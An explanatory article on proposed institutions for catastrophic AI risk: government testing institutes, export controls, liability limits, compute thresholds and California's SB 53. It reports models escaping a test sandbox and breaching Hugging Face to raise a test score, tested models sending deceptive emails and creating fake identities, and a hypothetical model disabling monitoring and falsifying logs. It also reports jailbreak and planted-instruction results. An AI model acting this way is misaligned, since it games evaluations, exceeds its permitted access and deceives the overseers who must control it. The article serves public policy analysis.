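# Institutions proposed to protect the public from catastrophe and extinction caused by advanced AI

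## Why special institutions are proposed for catastrophic AI risk

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train AI models that grow more capable every few months. Many researchers, lawmakers and employees of these companies think such models could one day kill large numbers of people or end humanity. Hundreds of scientists and company heads expressed this worry by signing the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. Governments have begun to set up bodies that watch the companies, and campaigners and legislators have proposed stronger ones. Some of these bodies can only test a model and give an opinion, while others, including a proposed treaty organization, could forbid anyone to build one.

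Developers are the companies and other bodies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a mass scale. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that developers in California and New York must by law disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has its own definition. Extinction risk is the risk that every human dies. About 8 billion people are alive, which is 160 million times the 50-person threshold in the state laws, and extinction would leave nobody to rebuild or learn from the mistake.

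Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider extinction, a collapse of civilization from which the survivors can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen slowly and in material comfort. People live across the globe in very different circumstances, so a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would probably leave survivors. They argue that anyone who predicts extinction must therefore explain separately why intervention would fail and why survival and adaptation would fail, since evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. They do not estimate any probabilities, and they note that many of the scenarios depend on abilities that no system has yet demonstrated.

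Writers on the subject usually name three routes to catastrophe. In misuse, a person uses a model that works as intended to cause harm, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. In loss of control, a model pursues an aim that its developer did not intend, and people cannot correct or stop it. This could happen without the model being hostile or conscious, because gaining resources and avoiding interruption may help it do a wide range of tasks. In an accident, a model or the organization running it fails, and the failure spreads, for instance because many hospitals or power grids depend on the same software. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, named loss of control and misuse among the serious risks and added that a race driven by commercial incentives can make them worse.

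### A risk imposed on people who did not agree to it

The ethical argument for outside oversight is that a few firms decide how fast to build frontier models and with what precautions, while the risk of death falls on everyone, including people who have never used an AI system. No company has sought the public's consent to this risk, and people cannot opt out of it. Even a low probability matters, because a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone alive comes to 800,000 expected deaths.

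Lack of consent alone does not settle whether companies may impose the risks of advanced AI on the public. Motorists and chemical plants also impose some risk of death on strangers, and a society that insisted on unanimous consent would have to forbid both. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of such cures. He may be right, but societies do not normally let a chemical company decide how much risk its neighbors should tolerate. They give that decision to a public authority, which can weigh the cures against the deaths without a financial stake in either. The defensible ethical claim is therefore that such an authority, rather than the companies, should decide whether to take the risk, and this claim holds even for someone who thinks the risk is worth taking.

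### Five jobs for an overseer

Oversight is an outside body's power to see what a developer does, set requirements, check that the developer meets them, and compel changes. In practice it involves five jobs, and a body can have the power to do one without the others.

1. See. The body finds out which models exist, including those a developer uses only inside the company, what they can do, and what has gone wrong with them.
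2. Set standards. It decides which tests and safeguards a developer must have, and how much risk is too much.
3. Verify. It checks the developer's claims. It may do so by evaluation, which means testing what a model can do or tends to do, or by audit, an outside check of whether the developer's safety practices are adequate and match its claims.
4. Stop. It can delay, restrict or forbid a model. Under a rule of prior approval, nobody may train or release a model until an authority has cleared it. An emergency order works the other way around: the model goes ahead unless the government steps in because it thinks catastrophe is imminent.
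5. Learn from incidents. It collects reports of failures, investigates them, and changes the rules for every developer, including those that have not yet had the same accident.

A body that can stop models but cannot see inside the company will not know when to act. The fifth job gets the least attention. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that company policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what happens once prevention fails. Other dangerous fields assign that work in advance. The International Health Regulations require governments to report warning signs of an outbreak within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a common vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so that nobody has to argue over terms during one. For AI, Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers, infrastructure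 operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans in advance. Some plans would be backed by bonds, which the filer would forfeit if the trigger occurred and it did nothing.

### Why not leave it to markets and courts

Many products become safer without a special regulator because customers avoid dangerous ones and injured people sue. Advocates of new institutions think both mechanisms fail for catastrophic AI risk.

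The market gives developers too little incentive to be cautious, because each bears the full burden of its own caution while the benefit spreads to everyone, including rivals. Mengesha describes this kind of safety as a public good, which firms predictably undersupply. Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes the problem worse. In experiments modeled on climate change, players must together contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Developers are in much the same position, since nobody knows at what level of capability the serious danger begins. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the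 acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks competition can also improve companies' safety practices. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies take an interest in a practice once a few recruits have mentioned it. This plausibly explains how an easy and visible practice spreads, though it rests on one employer's experience. It is less persuasive for a measure that would delay a company by months in a race, and Amodei also asks for legislation in the same essay.

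Courts have a different weakness: they can take from a firm only what it has. Suppose a model carries a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion.

If the firm that built it is worth $200 billion, no court can collect more than that, and its expected liability is

0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion.

Other people bear the remaining $48 billion of expected harm. Suppose that a safety measure costing $10 billion would halve the risk. It would be worth $25 billion to society but would save the firm only $1 billion in expected liability, so a manager who considered only the shareholders' interest would refuse it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The example overstates how well liability works, since it assumes that victims always prove their case.

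Liability works better for smaller harms. The firm in the example would have to pay for all the harm it caused up to $200 billion, which gives it good reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would extend this range, although no single insurer could pay out $5 trillion. Liability fails entirely in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case.

### Compute thresholds

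An institution meant to act before anyone is hurt needs a way to identify which models to focus on. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to identify them by the amount of computation used in training. A compute threshold is the amount above which legal duties apply, often 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication.

A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 leading AI chips of the generation announced in 2022, running for 100 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $140 million. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of those are useful in a real training run, so one chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 useful operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Much of the appeal of measuring training compute is that hobbyists and university departments would not reach this scale by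 accident. A developer also knows how much compute a run will use before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists.

A computation threshold is a poor measure of danger, partly because training methods improve. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth of that in three years and could fall below the legal threshold without becoming any safer. Developers also use growing amounts of computation after the initial training run, both to train models further and to let finished models work longer on each problem, and a statute may or may not count this. They can also make a small model more capable by training it on the outputs of a large one. Harm also depends heavily on where people use a model. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that fairly limited systems can create hard control problems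 if users deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. An authority can use a threshold to decide which developers to question first, but it still needs to question them.

### What the companies do on their own

Without strong outside control, AI developers have written their own rules, called safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels, OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" risk categories, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Under each framework, when a test shows that a model has reached a certain dangerous ability, the company must put stronger safeguards in place or hold the model back. Mengesha credits these documents with clear triggers, named decision-makers and firm promises to halt. However, each framework handles one type of hazard at a time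 and deals mainly with the company's own conduct, with little on how several companies would respond to a crisis that involves them all. Anthropic's framework also allows it to lower a required safeguard if a competitor passes the same threshold without one, so the competitive pressure that makes outside oversight attractive can also weaken a company's own rules.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and its alignment (how far its behavior matches what people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than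 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to alignment and related projects. As an experiment, Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making its successors more capable.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff would keep doing research with the models they already have. The 14-day wait would postpone dangerous capabilities for longer, provided that Anthropic keeps to it as AI research speeds up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould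 and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait before each new model assists AI research | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
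| 60-day wait (60–90 days in Lifland's case) | About 2 months later; about 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

These figures all come from one model of a process that nobody has yet observed, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are, but their order of magnitude is still informative. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about Anthropic, which could lose much of its lead, even if the rest of the world gains only a few days. The public-good argument predicts roughly this result for a company acting alone. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), where he compared the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, with Anthropic offering to slow to 85.

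ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence against the idea that markets always penalize caution. It may equally mean that investors expected the delay to cost very little.

Anthropic's pause also raises the problem of verification. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and be moving its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would blow the whistle on a fake pause. Outside evaluators have had some access to the company. Shortly before the pause, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research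 (METR) examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR was there at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic alone will decide in January whether it has made enough progress to resume.

### The July 2026 incident

An incident at OpenAI that summer had already shown how much depends on such invitations. While the company was testing how well its models could find weaknesses in software, the models broke out of the test environment, reached the open internet, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There they took information that helped them score higher on the test. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the intrusion.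 Booth reports that observers regard the incident as the first real-world case of loss of control, and that although the immediate damage was limited, the consequences could have been far worse in a hospital or a power grid.

*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed before the intrusion at Hugging Face on July 11. One internal team noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, another found related activity on June 27, and a security alert followed on July 5. After the intrusion, OpenAI needed about another week to work out what was going on. Around 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Nearly all ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, so a regulator that looked only at products on the market would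 have had no reason to know it existed.

No law required OpenAI to disclose any of this, because the damage fell far below the state thresholds. OpenAI brought in three respected researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization. They had six days to review well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries, and had to leave much of the reading to an OpenAI model that had itself been involved. OpenAI restricted them to the period from June 26 to July 13, although the activity had begun weeks earlier and continued afterward, and gave them no access to the unreleased model. Jackson and Ford accept that OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for the restrictions, but they object that the company under investigation chose both the investigators and what they could see, which an airline cannot do after an aviation accident.

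*House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that House members responded quickly, and by July 23 had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The government could not have used the shutdown power in this case until someone outside OpenAI knew about the problem. The incident shows that a leading developer can lose track of its own systems for weeks. It does not show that extinction is close, because the models were trying to get a better test score and people eventually regained control.

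### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known argument against building special institutions around AI catastrophe. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as a powerful tool like electricity or the internet. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean trivial. They expect the effects to be large but to spread slowly, because firms, professions and public services take a long time to reorganize around a new tool. In slides published by the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan estimates that this will take decades. If so, societies can adapt along the way, much as they did with earlier technologies.

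Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, meaning many defenses spread across society, such as better-protected computer networks and closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help no matter whose model an attacker uses. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they call the alternative, nonproliferation, brittle. It tries to keep dangerous AI in few hands, and that single chokepoint fails once a capable model leaks or a foreign developer catches up. The education researcher Stephen Downes draws three further objections from the piece. Extraordinary interventions restrict people because of anticipated harms, limit the liberty of actors who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures designed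 for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Critics dispute the premise. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. It adds that the policy advice may still be right, because an abnormal technology makes strong defenses more urgent. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, criticizes skeptics for confidently dismissing the prospect of superintelligence within a few years when AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's own research weakens the assumption that the technology will stay stable long enough for society to adapt to it, though it does not refute the decades-long timetable, which concerns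 AI's spread through society.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience is also difficult in practice, because it needs action and money from far more people than a rule aimed at a few developers does, and governments have been slow to provide either. Mengesha wants far more investment in coping with failure, but still holds that prevention comes first where the stakes are existential. Resilience can greatly reduce the damage from a severe cyberattack, but a society cannot recover from extinction, and a rule that waits for demonstrated harm would come too late to prevent it.

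On most of the five jobs, the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor call reducing uncertainty a first-rate goal of policy, and a government can hardly reduce it without seeing what developers are doing, checking their claims and studying incidents like the one in July. The two sides disagree mainly about the power to stop a model because of something it might do. Whether that power is worth its drawbacks depends largely on whether the first major AI disaster will be small enough to learn from, and neither side has much evidence about that.

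## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

The first bodies that governments set up for frontier AI can test models but cannot stop them. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) get access to models by agreement with the developers, often before release. They report their findings to the developer and to their own governments, and the developer decides what to do. Of the five jobs of an overseer, the institutes do a good deal of seeing and verifying and some work on standards.

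### Origins, names and money

The British institute began in 2023 as a task force with an initial £100 million. That November, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on cyberattacks, weapons and crime. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament, so it has no legal right to demand access to a model, and a later minister could close it without one too.

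The Biden administration announced an American counterpart at the same time. It placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute also had no statute of its own. In June 2025 NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would reform it into CAISI, which would serve as industry's main point of contact in the government. By November 2026 the center's name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

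Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A single training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, roughly 14 times as much.

### How a pre-release test works

Developers have to agree before a government institute can test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024 and promised access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI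 removed the details of the new agreements from its website later that month without explanation.

The developer then hands over the model, often with its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) reduced or removed. Evaluators want to know what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole the weights. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Access to those settings is an advantage over most private evaluators, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain secrets.

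Some of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI produced to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. A benchmark score is only indirect evidence that a model would help a real attacker. In an uplift study, which gives more direct evidence, researchers assign the same task to two groups of volunteers, one with the model and one without, and compare how many succeed.

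Such studies are slow. Suppose that 20% of volunteers succeed without the model and 35% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.15² ≈ 135

people in each group, where 7.85 follows from the two chosen error rates. Recruiting 270 people and supervising them through laboratory work would be hard to fit into the few weeks before a release. Evaluators therefore have to lean on quicker substitutes, and the field has not settled how to run or interpret them. In November the center asked for public comment on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

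After testing a model, the evaluators share their results with the developer and with officials. NIST hopes this will lead to "voluntary product improvements". The developer may repair the model, delay it, add a filter or change nothing. If evaluators found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, they could warn the company and the White House, but the center could not delay the release.

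### Two published evaluations

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from the user's task.

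These results matter to a business choosing a model, but they are less informative about catastrophe, since anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could test the models without permission and owed the company no confidentiality. Such testing is useful, but as a result the public learns most about the developer that never signed an agreement. In a letter of June 26, Senator Budd's office (2026) praised this work for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms" and cited a second DeepSeek evaluation from May.

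In July 2026, the British institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access switched on and important cyber safeguards switched off. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during the tests. They manipulated people who maintain real software, sent deceptive emails, and created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, but the institute traced all 19 to a few connected behaviors, so the counts are a poor basis for ranking the two models.

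The institute's researchers do not fully understand why the models went beyond the test environment, and they are building new network controls and live monitoring. The institute disclosed an embarrassing failure, which is a reason to trust the information it provides. The episode also shows that a public evaluator can cause the kind of accident it exists to prevent, and needs some oversight of its own.

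### The June order and the export controls

In 2026 the White House took over much of the American side of this work. President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21 but postponed it because he worried that it would make the United States lose its lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

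Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Because coverage depends only on cyber capabilities, a model with alarming abilities in biology but ordinary ones in hacking would not be covered.

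About two weeks later, the government forced two models off the market anyway. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify it. The administration then imposed export controls, and Anthropic removed public access to both models worldwide because it could not screen out foreign users in real time. White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could circumvent the safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible to give. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic blocked the jailbreak. Also in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6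 to vetted organizations at the White House's request.

So the United States could in practice stop a model, using a power that Congress had designed for exports and that officials applied without a published standard. After June, developers will hesitate to turn down a nominally voluntary review. This makes the scheme stronger than its written terms suggest, but also less predictable, and the pressure comes from the White House rather than from the evaluators who know most about the models.

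Officials finished the voluntary review framework by the August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents. Several developers went to Washington on August 4 to review it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan gathered from people familiar with the meeting and other press reports that the framework covers closed, state-of-the-art models that present national security risks, though neither state of the art nor national security risk is clearly defined. It appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington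 most.

### The bill and the departures

On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which would establish CAISI by statute and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep agreements with developers voluntary and give the director no regulatory or enforcement authority. The center would receive $20 million a year and could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. The law would expire after five years.

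Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million insufficient. Roll Call reports that he offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the cap on experts, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The FRONTIER Act would bypass the center and give stronger powers to a new Commerce Department office.

The bill would also bar officials from publishing what a developer tells the center without the company's consent, and bar federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. The director could publish the center's evaluations, but the bill does not make clear whether a result that depends on a company's confidential model counts as the company's information. If it does, a state regulator could not act on the center's finding of a serious danger.

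The center has had trouble keeping leaders. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it, then replaced Burns with Chris Fall during onboarding, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned on July 20, three months into the job. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the department promised a permanent head within weeks.

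In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division that still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Paul Christiano had led alignment work at OpenAI and was later head of AI safety at the institute under its original name. By November he was running the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), had recently joined OpenAI's board.

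### Whether voluntary access is enough

Governments had good reasons to start with institutes of this kind. In 2023 few officials knew how to test a frontier model, and any rules they wrote without that knowledge would probably have been bad. A developer also has more reason to hand over an unfinished model with its safeguards removed if the recipient cannot use the results against it. The arrangement also produced results quickly. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or roughly two a month since the first agreements, including some of models that were still unreleased. Congress did not make testing compulsory during that period.

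The testing depends on developers' continued goodwill. In April 2024, about six months after the Bletchley Park summit, Politico reported that most leading developers had still not let the British institute test their models before release. Access later improved, but developers still have the most to gain from withholding a model when they expect it to test badly, so a voluntary scheme is most likely to miss the models that most need testing. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if the criteria for coverage are too narrow or the review is too short.

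A review that starts 30 days before release would also come too late for a model like the one in the July incident, or would never happen if the model were never released. That model was unreleased, and OpenAI researchers traced the incident back to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another, according to Nolan. The secret framework reportedly limits use of a model by the developer's own staff during the review, but only for those 30 days.

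The argument from trust has merit, but it supports keeping developers' information confidential more than it supports leaving an institute without powers. Aviation authorities, for example, protect pilots who report their own mistakes and can still ground an aircraft. An AI institute could likewise keep a developer's secrets and have the right to demand a model for testing, even if another body decided whether to stop the model.

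Governments can also weaken their own institutes. Senator Budd's office wrote its letter in response to reports in June that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results, and asked the White House to let the center resume where possible. In November PBS News said that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A statute would make the center more permanent, but not necessarily more independent of the president. Lau and colleagues note that the Supreme Court ruled in June that presidents may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and that the reasoning could apply to an AI commission that enforces the law.

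### Effects on the developers

OpenAI has provided the clearest public evidence that the institutes have had an effect. In September 2025 the company reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The company also credited the British institute with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

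This is the developer's own account, and the best-documented repair was easy to make and protected its customers. A finding that called for months of delay would strain the relationship between institute and developer far more. Outsiders cannot tell whether either institute has ever persuaded a developer to hold back a model, because the agreements let the company and the government keep the results confidential. When a company releases a model on schedule, the evaluators may have found nothing, or the company may have fixed a problem privately or ignored a warning.

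## California's disclosure law and the states that followed

California was the first state to require some of the disclosures that developers had previously made voluntarily. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. It does not give any official the power to test or block a model.

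### The bill that Newsom vetoed

A year earlier to the day, Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training began, keep the ability to shut the model down, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have needed an independent audit every year from 2026, and the attorney general could have requested the unredacted report.

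Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over the bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Governor of California (2024) vetoed it, objecting that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics also feared that the bill's fixed compute threshold would become obsolete.

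Newsom asked a group of experts for an alternative. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June, and Wiener based SB 53 on its advice. An analysis for the California Assembly that September called the new bill "very light-touch". SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's annual audit, protocol before training and shutdown requirement.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. The July version would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to an earlier analysis for the California Assembly (2025). Under the final act, the Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, so the objection to a fixed threshold still stands. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the weakening followed lobbying by the technology industry.

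### Who has to publish, and what

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. It excludes the computation a finished model uses to work longer on a problem. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was more than $500 million the year before.

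A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing can therefore be a frontier developer without being a large one. It must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases, such as the intended uses, but it does not need a safety framework. The penalties apply only to large developers, so this start-up would not be fined even if it concealed an incident.

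A large developer's framework has to cover ten subjects. The central ones are how the company determines whether a model has a dangerous capability, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The company also has to explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents, and manages the risk that a model used internally will evade human supervision. The act lets the company decide how to address each subject. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

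With each release, a large developer must summarize its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may black out trade secrets and security details. For models it uses internally, it sends confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the act excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

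These provisions apply only to catastrophic risk above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A slow and permanent loss of human influence, one of the outcomes that Sienicki and Sienicki consider, would fall outside the act because it would involve no single incident.

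### One incident, from discovery to report

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco uses an unreleased model to maintain its own software. On March 1 an engineer finds that the model has been switching off a monitoring program during routine work and falsifying the logs to hide it, though nobody has been hurt.

The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". Most kinds of incident under the act require harm that has already happened: a person dies or is injured because someone stole or tampered with the weights or because the developer lost control of a model, or a catastrophic risk materializes. The remaining kind, which fits the example better, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the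 company is the first to judge that. If its staff conclude that the model was only trying to get rid of a slow program, they may report nothing.

If they decide that the incident qualifies, they have 15 days from discovery, until March 16, to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the model had been interfering with the controls of a chemical plant and workers might have died at any moment, the company would have had 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. The report to the office needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and a statement of whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents (Governor of California, 2025), although the office has no duty to review their reports.

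The office must review the company's report and may pass it to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or another state agency. The act gives it no further powers, so it cannot demand the logs, inspect the model, order a repair or have the model switched off. The report is exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will at most see it summarized in an anonymized annual report, starting in 2027.

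If the company fails to report, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, roughly the smallest the state can fine, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue and about 0.7% of the cost of the $140 million training run described earlier. A fine this small deters companies mainly by embarrassing them.

The definitions also mean that if foreign spies copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would have no duty under the act to report the theft until somebody died or was injured.

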